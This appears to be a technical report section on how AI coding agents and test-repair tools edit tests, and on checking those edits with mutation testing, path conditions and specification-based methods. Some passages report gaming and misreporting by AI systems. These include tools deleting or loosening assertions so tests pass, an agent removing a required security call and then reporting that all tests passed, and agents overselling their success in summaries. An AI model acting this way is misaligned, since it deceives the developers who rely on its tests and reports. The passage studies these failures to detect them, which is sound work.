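The paper reports tests of seven combinations of agent software and model. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 45.7% to 49.4%. The average was about 60% for breaking tests, 53% for missing tests and 36% for stale tests.

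Stale tests can be hard to find because they may still pass, as one did in the jsoup task. The change altered line breaks and indentation in the library's HTML output, but a test called `unwrap` removed line breaks before comparing the text, and it passed both before and after the change. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted output. One agent relied on failures to find affected tests. It found two of the three breaking tests only when it ran the full suite, because they were in a different package from the tests it had tried first. Even the full run did not expose `unwrap`, because that test still passed.

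Tracing calls finds more stale tests than the agents do, but it raises far too many false alarms. A simple program that flagged every test with a direct call to changed code found 59.1% of the stale tests, compared with an average of 42.2% for the agents. But developers had changed or added only 2.0% of the tests it flagged, and it raised more than 39,000 false alarms.

The low score for stale tests may partly reflect how TEBench labels them. TEBench counts a passing test as stale if the developers edited it, while TestEvo-Bench excludes such edits as refinements because the reason may be as minor as a typo. TEBench does remove commits whose test changes had no measurable effect, but the remaining commits can still include some tidying. Running the edited test on the old code would help distinguish tidying from real updates. The test should fail there if it now detects the code change and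 still pass if it was only tidied.

The instructions may also have encouraged agents to let failing tests guide their work. They warned that passing tests alone were insufficient, but allowed an agent to stop once the tests passed and coverage was adequate, which is where the best agent stopped in the jsoup task. An agent told to review every test of the changed function might do better.

These agents edited tests that weren't failing, but often the wrong ones. When the developers changed a single test method, the agents changed about 3.6 on average. If an edit loosens a test that wasn't failing, the test will usually pass in all four runs, and a reviewer can tell that it now checks less only by reading its assertions.

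## Mutation testing of edited tests

Cross-version runs usually miss it when a passing test is loosened, because neither version of the program contains the kind of fault the old test would have caught. Mutation testing supplies such faults. A tool makes many copies of the production code, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy.

Each faulty copy is a mutant. The tool creates mutants with simple rules called mutation operators, such as replacing `+` with `-` or `>=` with `>`. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it; otherwise the mutant survives. All the tests have to pass on the original code first, because a test that already fails would seem to kill every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

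A test usually needs an assertion that checks the result to kill a mutant, so mutation testing can reveal gaps that coverage doesn't show. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a developer's account of building a web application with agents, describes a file with 100% statement coverage but no unit tests of its own. A large acceptance test happened to run the code, but 13 mutants of the file survived.

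### Comparing kill sets

To examine a test edit, a checker keeps the production code fixed, runs the old and new tests on the same mutants, and records which mutants each suite kills. Writing *K*(old) and *K*(new) for the two kill sets, and a backslash for "without", the useful results are

lost = *K*(old) \ *K*(new)

gained = *K*(new) \ *K*(old)

A lost mutant is a version of the program that the old suite rejected and the new suite accepts, so the edit must be a weakening or a replacement. A gained mutant is a version that the old suite accepted and the new suite rejects. An edit that produces both is a replacement. If both suites reject the same mutants, the edit may still have weakened the suite, because the mutants are a tiny sample of all possible versions of the program.

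Comparing the two scores is easier, but a newly killed mutant can offset one that the tests no longer kill. Suppose that, after edit A, another agent adds a test that an order of exactly 60 ships free, and loosens the test for 55 to accept any cost of at least 0. The added test kills the mutant in which `>=` becomes `>`, which no test caught before. The loosened test no longer kills the mutant with the old threshold of 50. The score stays the same, but the suite can no longer detect a return to the old rule.

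A low mutation score isn't evidence of weakening either, because a suite can be weak from the start. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), where coding agents write test suites from specifications, most agents' tests had validity scores of 88% to 96%, but the mutation scores ranged from only 38% to 56%.

The reviewer can also check, for each lost mutant, whether the task allows its behavior. The mutant with a threshold of 50 ships an order of 55 free, which the task does not allow. When the search function no longer has to sort its results, the relaxed test no longer catches a mutant that returns them in descending order. The task allows that order, so the test should not catch this mutant.

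### Five mutants of the shipping function

The next table shows the results of applying five faults to the shipping function. The first column of results is for the old tests run on the old code, and each of the other columns is for one edit's tests run on that edit's code.

| Mutant | Old tests | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C | Edit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives |
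| The condition is negated | killed | killed | killed | killed | killed |
| 0 becomes 1 | killed | killed | killed | killed | killed |
| The fee rises by one | killed | killed | killed | killed | killed |
| The threshold takes the other version's value | killed | killed | survives | survives | killed |
| Total killed | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The first mutant survives every version of the tests because none of them checks an order exactly at the threshold. That gap existed before the task, so none of the edits caused it. With edits B and C, the tests also miss the last mutant, which sets the threshold back to 50.

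That mutant of the new code is the old function, so running the new tests on the old code, as in a cross-version run, amounts to mutation testing with a single mutant, the reverted change. This mutant is useful, but an ordinary tool might not produce it. A tool that changes numbers by adding one would set the threshold to 61, and the tests from edits A, B and C would all miss that. If 61 replaced 50 among the five mutants, all three suites would kill three of them, and the comparison would show no difference between the suites. A checker should therefore add the reverted change to its mutants.

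A larger change can also be reverted piece by piece. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) split patches into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, reverted one block at a time and reran each task's tests. In the developers' own patches for SWE-bench Verified, 33% of the code blocks could each be reverted without any test failing. When they also compared the program's behaviour on extra inputs, only 3% of the blocks still seemed unnecessary. So tests that fail when a whole change is reverted can still leave many of its parts unchecked.

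Edit D scores as well as edit A because mutation testing treats the current code as correct. A sixth mutant that lowered edit D's fee from 6 to 5 would correct the program, but edit D's tests would still kill the mutant, raising their mutation score.

### Refactored tests

*Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring* (Parsai, Murgia and colleagues, 2015) proposed this kind of comparison for edits that are supposed to change only how tests are written. Developers can rely on tests to reveal mistakes when they refactor production code, but they have no such check when they refactor the tests.

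The first case was a small payroll program. One test checked that an engineer earned at least 2,000, a manager at least 2,500 and a salesman at least 1,500. The researchers split it into three tests and planted a copy-and-paste mistake that lowered the manager's expected minimum to 1,500. All tests passed before and after the edit, and statement and branch coverage stayed at 100%. The mutation tool LittleDarwin made two mutants by swapping plus and minus signs. The original test killed the one in the manager's pay calculation, but the edited tests killed neither, so the mutation score fell from 50% to 0%.

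With only two mutants, these percentages mean little, but seeing one mutant change from killed to surviving led the researchers to the faulty test. The other mutant probably raised somebody's pay, which a test for a minimum can't detect.

Comparing assertions could also have caught the mistake, because "at least 2,500" implies "at least 1,500". But the tool would first have had to match a minimum inside a shared helper with an assertion in a new test method, whereas mutation testing doesn't require matching anything within the tests.

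The second case was Codec, an open-source Java project whose developers had broken up a large test class. They had changed the production code at the same time, so the researchers ported the test refactoring back to the previous version to compare the old and refactored tests on identical production code. Both suites killed the same number of mutants, and the researchers concluded that the refactoring had preserved the tests' behaviour. Equal numbers don't quite establish this, since the refactored tests could have missed some mutants that the old tests killed and killed others that the old tests missed.

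Parsai and colleagues also describe a masking effect, in which one test stops killing a mutant but another still kills it. With edit A's code and tests, the test for 55 kills three mutants: the negated condition, the higher fee and the old threshold. With edit B, it kills none of the five. The suite as a whole stops killing only the old-threshold mutant, because the test for 20 still kills the other two.

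Recording which tests kill each mutant separates one test's kills from those of the rest of the suite. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) cites an earlier study of Apache Ant, a Java build tool, in which the whole suite killed 44 of 55 mutants, but the test for the mutated code killed only 35 by itself. Comparing whole suites would have credited that test with the other nine kills.

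After a masked loss, the suite still catches the fault, but with fewer tests than before. The loss also shows what the agent did to the test. The suite's kill set is more relevant to the decision to merge, while the edited test's own kills are better for judging the edit.

### When the production code changes too

For a fair comparison, both suites must pass on the same unmutated code. When a task changes behaviour, often no version of the code passes both. Matching faults across the two versions by hand, as in the table of five mutants, avoids this problem and is easy for a one-line function. For larger programs there are three options, each of which misses some cases.

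The first is to mutate only lines that the task left alone. The checker puts the same fault in the same unchanged line of both versions, then runs the old tests on the old mutant and the new tests on the new one. This can reveal that an agent has loosened checks on behaviour outside the task. It can't examine changed lines, though, and the task changes the shipping function's only line of logic. A kill can also disappear even if the tests weren't weakened, for example because the new code no longer uses the mutated line.

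Alternatively, the checker can port the test edit back to the old code, as in the Codec case, but only if the edited tests pass there. The tests from edits B and C do, and they kill three mutants of the old function, while the old tests kill four. The tests from edits A and D fail on the old code, so the checker can't judge them this way. Porting back is therefore most useful for edits that pass on both versions, which are also the edits a cross-version run doesn't explain.

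The third option is to use only the new code and ignore any old test that fails on it. Goel and colleagues did this for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with 1,962 mutants in the code that agents had changed:

| Tests | Share of mutants killed |
|---|---|
| Test files that the agent touched, before its edits | 45.6% |
| The tests that the agent added or edited, on their own | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own tests for the task | 77.1% |
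| The same touched files, after the agent's edits | 79.7% |

The study also reports a "net gain" of 58.8% for the added and edited tests. This is much larger than the difference between 68.1% and 45.6% because it excludes a kill only if the same test made it before the edit. A kill that only a neighbouring test made before the edit still counts as a gain.

The results suggest that agents' test edits usually add a good deal of checking, but the study includes only patches that solve the task, and agents have more reason to weaken tests when they can't solve it. The totals also don't show how many mutants the old tests killed but the edited ones missed.

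Ignoring failing tests also means that the more old tests an agent breaks, the easier it is to improve on the rest. On the new shipping function, the old test for 55 fails and is ignored, and the tests for 20 and 80 kill three of the five mutants. Edits B and C also kill three, so they seem to have lost nothing. Edit D looks like the best of the four. Its wrong fee makes the old test for 20 fail too, leaving only the test for 80, which kills two mutants. Edit D's own tests kill four, so it appears to gain two, while edit A gains only one.

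### Assertions lost in automated repair

Tools for repairing outdated tests have mostly aimed to produce tests that compile, pass and cover the changed code. An example in *MuMuTestUp* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test can do all three without checking anything.

A pull request to Wikidata Toolkit, a Java library, changed the identifier that a method returns for text properties, but a test still expected the old one. The right repair was to replace the expected value, but ReAccept, a repair tool based on a language model, deleted the assertion. It kept the call to the method and left a comment that further assertions might be needed. The repaired test runs the same production code as before but no longer checks the identifier.

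In another project, Sniffy, the developers had replaced the method that switches a setting on or off, and the new method has a different name. ReAccept deleted the outdated call from the test but kept the assertion that the setting is off, which now checks only the default value.

Tian and colleagues' tool, MuMuTestUp, uses surviving mutants to prevent such losses. Once a repaired test passes, it runs a mutation tool on the focal method, the production method that the test mainly checks. It then adds a comment to each mutated line to record whether the mutant was killed, survived or was never reached by the tests. A language model turns the surviving mutants into instructions for stronger assertions, and the cycle repeats up to four times. The tool keeps the best version because a later round can make the test worse. In the Wikidata case, it kept the assertion and corrected the expected value.

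The researchers evaluated it on 571 outdated tests from 183 pull requests in ten Java projects. On the new code, 401 of these tests no longer compiled and 155 failed. The other 15 still passed but covered less of the focal method or had a lower mutation score. Only six of the 571 were in the dataset because of a lower mutation score.

| Tool | Language model | Repaired tests that pass | Mutation score |
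|---|---|---|---|
| MuMuTestUp | GPT-4.1 | 78.28% | 72.39% |
| TestUpdater | GPT-4.1 | 56.22% | 62.05% |
| No repair tool | GPT-4.1 | 48.86% | 61.20% |
| ReAccept | GPT-4.1 | 62.17% | 56.71% |
| TARGET | CodeT5+ | 46.41% | 56.35% |

MuMuTestUp's score is 10.3 percentage points above that of the next best tool. The paper reports this lead as 16.66%, which is the relative improvement. Without mutant feedback, the score falls to 65.88%, so the feedback accounts for roughly 6.5 of the 10.3 points. Each score covers only the tests that a tool repaired, which could favour a tool that succeeds only on easy cases. But MuMuTestUp also scored higher on the tests that both tools had repaired.

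One reason for caution is that the same mutation tool, PIT, supplied both the feedback and the final score, so the instructions targeted the kind of mutants used in the scoring. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), some earlier work avoided this circularity by using one mutation tool to improve the tests and another to evaluate them.

The feedback also covers only one production method. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) examined more than 2,500 cases of tests and code changing together in Java projects, and found that 70.9% of the broken tests call several changed methods. In one case from the Druid database, the test called two changed methods but failed because of a class it reached only indirectly, which had begun to store the original event instead of a copy. Mutants of one focal method would not show whether a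 repaired test still checks code it reaches only indirectly.

ReAccept got more tests to pass than GPT-4.1 did without a repair tool, but its tests had a lower mutation score. Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) looked for this pattern directly in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*. They compared several ways of having a language model fill in the missing assertion in 500 Java tests. One tool, ChatAssert, runs each new assertion and prompts the model to repair it if it fails. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, 68.4% of ChatAssert's assertions passed, compared with 55.0% for a single prompt.

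The researchers compared the strength of the assertions using only tests that every method had passed, and measured mutant kills relative to those of the developers' own assertion. ChatAssert scored 87.54% and the single prompt 92.77%. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 86.31% and 91.65%. An assertion that is always true scored about 40%, because many mutants make the test fail before it reaches the assertion. Above that 40% baseline, ChatAssert's repaired assertions added about a tenth less than the single prompt's.

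In one example of this loss, the model first asserted that a pool held exactly one connection, then that it held at least one, and finally only that the object managing the connections existed. The first two assertions failed because they used the wrong name for the pool. Correcting the name would have fixed the original, exact assertion.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, the case study of the system that dropped a navigation test, describes a similar edit. In the fourth round of repairs, the system replaced a check that a value equals 5 with a check that it is "truthy", which in JavaScript includes every number except 0 and NaN. A mutant that returned 6 would survive the new check.

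The ChatAssert results don't isolate the effect of repeated repair, because ChatAssert also gives the model different prompts and retrieved examples. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) suggests a cleaner design, which starts different repairs from the same test and validates the resulting suites independently. A checker based on this design would compare the kill set after each round and keep the last version that lost no kills the task still requires.

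### Equivalent mutants and running time

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it. For example, changing `total >= 60` to `total > 59` produces one if order totals are always whole numbers. If totals can include cents, the same change introduces a fault, because an order of 59.50 would ship free. No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, and people have to judge many by hand.

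Equivalent mutants lower a suite's mutation score, but they don't affect the comparison of kill sets. They survive both the old and the new tests, so they don't count as lost kills unless a flaky test in the old suite failed by chance.

They do more harm when a tool or project requires a mutation score of 100%, as MuMuTestUp does by default until it runs out of rounds. To reach that score, an agent may add assertions about details that nobody specified. Of the 96,790 mutants that Goel and colleagues could have made from their agents' patches, 19.9% changed text. To kill such a mutant in an error message, a test has to check the exact wording.

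Running time is the more familiar objection. Running a two-minute test suite on 1,000 mutants, one after another, would take about 33 hours. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* found mutation testing too resource-intensive to run continuously and instead used smaller, incremental runs started by hand.

Checking a test edit takes much less work than scoring a whole suite. The new tests have to run only on mutants that the edited or deleted tests killed and that no unedited test kills. The other mutants either survived the old tests or are still killed by an unedited test, provided that test's fixtures and helpers haven't changed either. Restricting mutants to one method also reduces the work. MuMuTestUp took an average of 41.56 seconds per test with GPT-4.1, of which mutation testing took only about 6 seconds.

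Companies have narrowed the choice of mutants in other ways. Goel and colleagues at Microsoft mutated only lines the agents had changed. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Meta's ACH system generates mutants for particular classes of fault and then writes tests that kill them.

To find weakened tests, a checker should mutate the lines that the edited tests run, which coverage can identify. Mutating only changed lines makes sense for checking whether new code has been tested, but it can miss a weakened test of unchanged code. For example, to catch the widened tolerance in the sales tax test, the checker has to mutate the tax code, which the agent never touched.

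Getting the tests to run reliably may take more effort than waiting for them to finish. Goel and colleagues had to drop 115 of their 387 suitable tasks at the first check, mostly because of differences between software environments.

### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

Earlier research offers fairly favourable evidence that mutation testing shows how well a suite detects real faults, although few real bugs consist of a single swapped operator and a suite that kills many mutants might still miss the faults that matter. *Who Verifies the Builder?* reports that killing mutants correlates with detecting real faults, while coverage correlates only weakly with a suite's effectiveness after controlling for the number of tests. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) also describes the mutation score as a useful proxy for detecting real faults, and cites supporting results with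 faults that researchers planted by hand.

These findings concern test suite scores and don't measure how likely a project is to miss a real bug after an edit stops its tests from catching one mutant. For a single edit, it is more informative to read that mutant and decide whether the behaviour it changes would matter to a user.

The choice of mutation operators also limits what mutation testing can find. LittleDarwin swaps operators in the code but never changes a number, so it couldn't have produced the mutant that exposes edits B and C. Language models can write more varied mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could write faulty programs that pass a given set of tests. Given the tests and up to two retries, it succeeded 98.2% of the time on short programming problems. A checker could give a model the old and new tests and ask for a program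 that only the old ones reject. Any such program would prove that the edit allows behavior the old tests rejected, though the reviewer would still have to decide whether the task permits it.

Some tests fail to kill mutants because the mutation also changes their expected value. Suppose the constant `FREE_FROM` sets the free-shipping threshold at 60, and a test checks that an order of exactly `FREE_FROM` ships free. If a mutant changes the constant to 50, the test checks an order of 50 and passes. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* studied assertions of this kind with a fixed set of mutants. Making the expected values independent of the program's values raised the share of mutants detected from 26.09% to 45.65%, without adding any assertions. A test edit could introduce the same dependence by replacing the number 60 with `FREE_FROM`, which most reviewers would take for tidying.

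Programs already labeled correct or wrong can replace mutants. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) used them to evaluate repaired tests for short programming problems. The repair replaced each wrong expected value with the result of a reference solution, and the evaluation then ran the repaired tests on other programs. If the repair had made the tests accept everything, they would have stopped rejecting the wrong programs. The correct programs are just as useful, because edit D's tests would fail on any program that charges the right fee. Most projects have no such collection, but undoing an old bug fix gives them at least one real fault to test against.

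## Deciding whether the test or the code is wrong

When a test that used to pass fails after a change, the code may be faulty, the test may be obsolete, or both. Sometimes neither is wrong, as with a flaky test. A developer should fix the code if it is faulty and the test if it is obsolete, and changing the wrong one does harm. Edit D changes a correct test to fit a faulty program. *SpecGuard* describes the opposite mistake, in which an agent changed the code to pass a test that researchers had deliberately corrupted. The agent removed a call that resets a user's session identifier, a security measure the task had explicitly asked it to keep, and then reported that all tests passed.

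### Why the tests and the code cannot settle it

Two hypothetical shops have the same shipping function and the same three tests. The first asks its agent to raise the free-shipping threshold to 60. The second asks its agent for a threshold of 60 and a delivery fee of 6. Both agents submit edit D, which is wrong for the first shop and right for the second.

1. A check that reads only the old and new code and the old and new tests must give the same answer whenever all four are the same.
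2. All four are the same for both shops.
3. The right answer is different for each shop.

So any such check, however thorough, is wrong about one of the shops. This applies to assertion comparison, cross-version runs, mutation testing, and a language model that sees only the diff.

A failing test shows only that the code and the test disagree. Edit D's function returns 6 for an order of 20, and the old test expects 5. Changing either number to match the other makes the test pass, even if the code and the test are then both wrong.

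The old code produced 5 and the old test expected it, but this is evidence for keeping 5 only if one assumes that established behaviour should stay. Every task that changes behaviour is an exception to that assumption. For 55, the old code also produced the result its test expected, 0, and edit A is right to change it.

Some failures can be diagnosed without knowing the task. If the new function crashes on every order, the code is almost certainly at fault, whatever the shop asked for. Knowledge of the task is needed when the program returns a different but plausible value, which is also when a test edit is hardest to judge.

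The two shops differ only in what they asked for. The first shop's task gives no reason to change the test for an order of 20, but a reviewer has to read the task description to notice this.

### How often the test is at fault

Without a task description, a reviewer could go by how often the code, rather than the test, is at fault. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017) estimated this in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, using 61 Java projects on Travis CI, which builds a project and runs its tests after each change. They looked for single failed builds between two passing ones and recorded what the developers had changed to make the build pass again. They reran each failed build three times to find flaky failures. Of the 935 failures they could rerun, 120 (12.8%) gave mixed results. They attributed 74.1% of the other 815 to faults in the code and 25.9% to incorrect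 or obsolete tests.

Those last two figures are uncertain. Developers fixed 58.7% of the failures by changing only code, 19.3% by changing only tests, and 22.0% by changing both. The researchers divided the mixed cases according to the average share of changed lines in each kind of file. Depending on how those cases are assigned, the share of faulty tests could be anywhere from 19.3% to 41.3%. The count of flaky failures is probably too low, because a build that failed once and then passed all three reruns did not count as flaky.

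The study also treats whatever the developers did as correct. If a developer made a failing test pass by loosening it, the study counts the failure as a faulty test.

Most of the faulty tests were not clearly obsolete either. The clearest sign of an obsolete test is that a change to code alone breaks the build and a change to tests alone repairs it. Only 6.0% of the failures fit that pattern. Labuschagne and colleagues also read seven tests that had needed repair but had never exposed a fault. Only one had failed because of a change in functionality. The others included a test that failed at random and a new test that failed on its first run.

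Figures from industry vary even more. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites two studies that measured the share of failures caused by the tests. One found 27% to 53% for five automotive control units, and the other found 27% to 46% for two sets of tests at Huawei. For *Easy over Hard* (2024), people labeled 7,159 logs of failed tests from an industrial partner. They attributed 63.7% to bugs, 11.7% to the test scripts, and most of the rest to the test environment.

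The odds range from 12% to 53%, so they are of little use unless a project has measured its own. They also come from code that developers had already submitted for testing. An agent in the middle of a task has unfinished code, so its code is probably at fault more often.

### Learning to classify failures

In 2013, Hao and colleagues treated the question as a classification problem. They trained a decision tree, a series of simple questions learned from examples, on failed Java tests with known causes. As *What Causes My Test Alarm?* (2017) explains, its features included measures of how complex a test was and of how the program ran. Hao and colleagues tried the tree on two programs in three settings:

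- It learned from some failures in one version of a program and classified others in the same version.
- It learned from one version and classified failures in another.
- It learned from one program and classified failures in the other.

The last setting is the most realistic for a new project, which has no labeled failures of its own.

*What Causes My Test Alarm?* argues that collecting such features in large systems takes a lot of resources. Testers at the company in the study had used a simpler method, classifying failures with hand-written text patterns, but these were right only 20% to 30% of the time.

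A classifier of this kind can learn which failures usually come from obsolete tests, which helps a reviewer decide where to look first. It can't distinguish the two shops, because the failing test has the same features in both.

ReAccept (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the repair tool that deleted the assertion in the Wikidata example, first uses GPT-4 to identify which tests need an update, giving it the old code, the new code and the old test. In a preliminary experiment with no further guidance, the model tended to classify related tests as obsolete after any change to the code. The paper suggests this is probably because training data often shows code and tests changing together, and because the model may lack knowledge of particular projects. A coding agent with the same bias would treat the test as obsolete when its own mistake had caused the failure.

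To fix this, the researchers had the model draw general rules from past changes, then added those rules to the prompt. For example, a test probably needs an update if somebody has restructured procedural code into objects, but probably not if the change follows existing patterns and adds no new functionality. The researchers refined the rules over several rounds by studying the model's mistakes.

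The paper reports 98.13% accuracy on 2,231 test samples, but its counts work out to 96.5%. The same counts give a precision of 90.3% for tests flagged as obsolete, not the reported 95.57%. At either accuracy, the tool does much better than always answering "no update needed", which would be right 76.7% of the time.

ReAccept's combined accuracy at identifying and then updating obsolete tests is 60.16%, compared with 31.62% for the next best tool. When it only had to update tests already known to be obsolete, it succeeded on 71.84% of 103 samples. In both cases an update counts as a success if the test compiles, passes and runs the changed code, so an update that dropped an assertion could also count.

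Even a method that scored perfectly on this task might not be able to tell whether the test or the code is wrong. The labels record whether the developers changed the test along with the code. The code is always a version they committed, so "the code is wrong" is never a possible answer.

In one of the paper's examples, developers had renamed a method that calculates a probability, so its test needed only the new name. The model's first attempt also changed the inputs and replaced the expected value of 0.125 with 0.3. The compiler rejected the test because the method doesn't accept those inputs, and the model then restored the old value. But the process had no step for checking whether the renaming justified a different expected value.

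### What the old test was for

The old test is a record of what somebody wanted to check. In *Intent-Preserving Test Repair*, Li, d'Amorim and Orso (2019) tried to measure whether a repaired test still exercises the same behaviour as the original. Their tool, TRIP, repairs Java tests that no longer compile. It generates many possible repairs, keeps those that compile and pass on the new code, and ranks them by how closely they resemble the original when they run.

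TRIP makes the comparison with path conditions. A path condition lists what must be true of a test's inputs for the program to take the route that it took. One of the paper's examples is a function that adds the absolute values of two numbers, with a test that expects 5 for the inputs −2 and 3. If *x* and *y* stand for the inputs, the path condition is

*x* < 0, *y* ≥ 0 and −*x* + *y* = 5

The first two parts come from the function's branches, and the last comes from the assertion. TRIP computes the path condition of the old test on the old code and of each repaired test on the new code, then scores how similar the path conditions are in structure.

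This can expose a loss that comparing assertions would miss. In an example adapted from a real case, a test put a particular lookup table into an object and then checked how the object converted a special character to HTML. The new version of the program no longer let tests set the table directly. One possible repair deleted the line that set the table, and another supplied the table when creating the object. Both repaired tests pass with the original assertion, but only the second still uses that table, and TRIP ranks it higher.

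The researchers evaluated TRIP on 91 broken tests from four programs. It generated a correct repair for 72 of them and ranked that repair first for 63. A repair counted as correct if it was equivalent to the developers' own. In the four cases where TRIP ranked the correct repair 13th or lower, the methods under test just returned a constant, so the path conditions contained no useful information.

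Like ReAccept, TRIP assumes the new code is right. Its evaluation left out 110 tests that compiled but failed when they ran, because other tools already repaired those. These are also the tests most likely to have failed because of a fault in the code.

Checking how similar the edited test is to the old one wouldn't expose edit D either. For an order of 20, edits A and D take the same branch of the shipping function, and their path conditions differ only in the expected fee. The method is most useful when a task changes how other code calls a program without changing its results, because the updated test should then check the same behavior as the old one.

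### Sources of intent outside the tests and the code

The issue text or task description is the natural authority because it comes from whoever wants the change, but it leaves a lot out. *SpecGuard* used corrupted tests from 349 SWE-bench tasks, and in 51 of them the disputed assertion concerned behaviour that the issue never specified. An omission can mean either that the behaviour should stay the same, as with the delivery fee, or that the agent may choose, as with the wording of a new error message.

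A reference patch gives a clearer answer. In the shipping task, a correct patch returns 5 for an order of 20, so edit D's assertion is false. But the patch may be only one of several good solutions, and it exists only if somebody has already done the task, as in benchmarks and training sets. A reviewer of new work usually doesn't have one.

Documentation can describe behaviour that an issue takes for granted. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 178 publications and found that project documentation can help a model work out what a test should expect. It still lists oracle correctness as an open problem, because compiling and running a test doesn't show that its expected value is right. Documentation also goes out of date. If the shop's help page states that delivery costs 5 and is free from 50, the task has just made half of that sentence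 wrong. An agent that edits the help page in the same pull request can make the documentation agree with its mistake, so a reviewer should use the version from before the pull request.

A formal specification describes the required behaviour precisely enough for a computer to check. Few projects have one. Somebody has to write it, and a mistake in it will look as authoritative as the rest.

### Checking behaviour against a pull request's description

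Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, uses the text of a pull request to judge changes in behaviour. The tool, Testora, works in three steps:

1. A language model writes short programs that use the changed functions, covering both normal use and unusual cases.
2. Testora runs each program on the old and new code and looks for differences in the output. It reruns any that differ, to rule out random variation.
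3. A language model reads the title, description and commit messages and decides whether each difference was intended.

One pull request to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, was meant to let a statistical function accept more kinds of arrays. Testora found that the function now returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same data. The description gave no reason for the result to change, so Testora classified the change as unintended. The developers had already merged the pull request without noticing the difference. Another pull request was meant to improve precision, and Testora accepted its change to the last few decimal places.

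The same method, applied to edit D, would probably show that an order of 20 used to cost 5 and now costs 6, which raises the question of whether anybody wanted that change. The method doesn't rely on the project's tests, so an agent can't influence the result by editing them.

Testora found unintended changes in 30 pull requests to four Python projects. Of these changes, 19 introduced a new bug and 11 fixed an old one, so an unintended change isn't always harmful. The developers confirmed 10 of the 13 bugs that Pradel reported. Checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model fees.

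The classifier had 58% precision and 60% recall, so roughly two in five of its alarms were about intended changes, and it missed two in five of the unintended ones. That is accurate enough to help a reviewer decide what to look at, but not to block changes automatically. Newer models may do better.

The bigger risk with coding agents is that the agent writes the description. In Pradel's setting, the description records what a developer meant to do. An agent may write "updates the delivery fee to 6", and the check will then accept edit D as intended. For an agent's work, the classifier's input should include the original request instead of the agent's description.

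### Translating the task into a formal specification

*SpecGuard* tries to produce a formal specification without anyone having to write it. It treats the task description as trustworthy and the tests as suspect. One language model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in the proof language Lean. A second model translates the tests into Lean and must preserve them even if they look wrong. A third connects the specification to the translated tests, and Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both. If none can, the result is a certificate that others can check without trusting the models.

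Lean proves only that the two translations contradict each other, not that they match the original task. The researchers audited 60 certificates by hand and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious.

For the main experiment, they altered the tests in the 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task descriptions. They compared *SpecGuard* with a judge, a language model that could read the code and tests and gave a majority verdict over five attempts. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

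| Result | *SpecGuard* | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a conflict in an altered task | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Finds no conflict in an altered task | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Gives no verdict on an altered task | 34.9% | 0% |
| Reports a conflict in an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more of the conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. *SpecGuard*'s advantage is that when it missed a conflict, it usually gave no verdict, whereas the judge wrongly declared the task sound. It also produced a Lean certificate for 51.1% of the altered tasks. If a project also sent every undecided task to a person, it would catch about 92% of the conflicts but hold up about 24% of the sound tasks.

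In a second version of the experiment, the model that translates the tests saw both the original and the corrupted assertions. This showed it which condition had changed, and the share of certified conflicts rose from 51.1% to 67.0%. That version is closer to reviewing a test edit, since a pull request always contains the old and new assertions.

*SpecGuard* checks tasks before an agent starts work, but the same comparison could help sort test edits afterwards. Suppose the specification for the shipping task is "free from 60, otherwise 5":

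| Old assertion | Edited assertion | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the specification | Agrees with it | The test was obsolete, and the new version allows the right behaviour | Edit A, order of 55 |
| Agrees | Contradicts | The edit spoiled a correct test | Edit D, order of 20 |
| Contradicts | Contradicts | The test was obsolete, but its new value is wrong | Edit D, order of 55 |
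| Agrees | Agrees | Both versions allow the right behaviour, but the new one may be looser | A wider tolerance in the sales tax test |

The table separates edit D from edit A, which the earlier checks couldn't do. But edit B falls in the same row as edit A, because a fee of 5 is at least 0, so a reviewer still has to compare the assertions to catch edit B.

It also matters where the 5 in the specification came from. The task description gives only the threshold, so the model must have taken the fee from the existing code. If it read the agent's new code instead, it might copy the fee of 6 and approve edit D. *SpecGuard* lets the model use the code as context, but not as an authority on what the program should do. This restriction is hard to enforce in practice. When the issue didn't specify the disputed behaviour, the system certified a conflict in 32.0% of runs, presumably by filling the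 gap from the code or from general knowledge. Such a certificate may well be right, but it depends on the presumption that existing behaviour should stay.

Results on naturally occurring conflicts were weaker. The researchers collected 22 cases from GitHub in which people had reported that a test was wrong. *SpecGuard* found a conflict in nine, eight of them with a certificate. It gave no verdict on twelve and wrongly cleared one. The method also handles only behaviour that can be described as inputs and outputs, so it can't check things like timing.

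### What the agent's own explanation is worth

An agent usually describes its work when it finishes, and that description is the quickest place to look for the intent behind a change. In a study of 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang measured how often agents oversell their success with overconfident, misleading or false statements. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and in 0.1% of Transluce's own.

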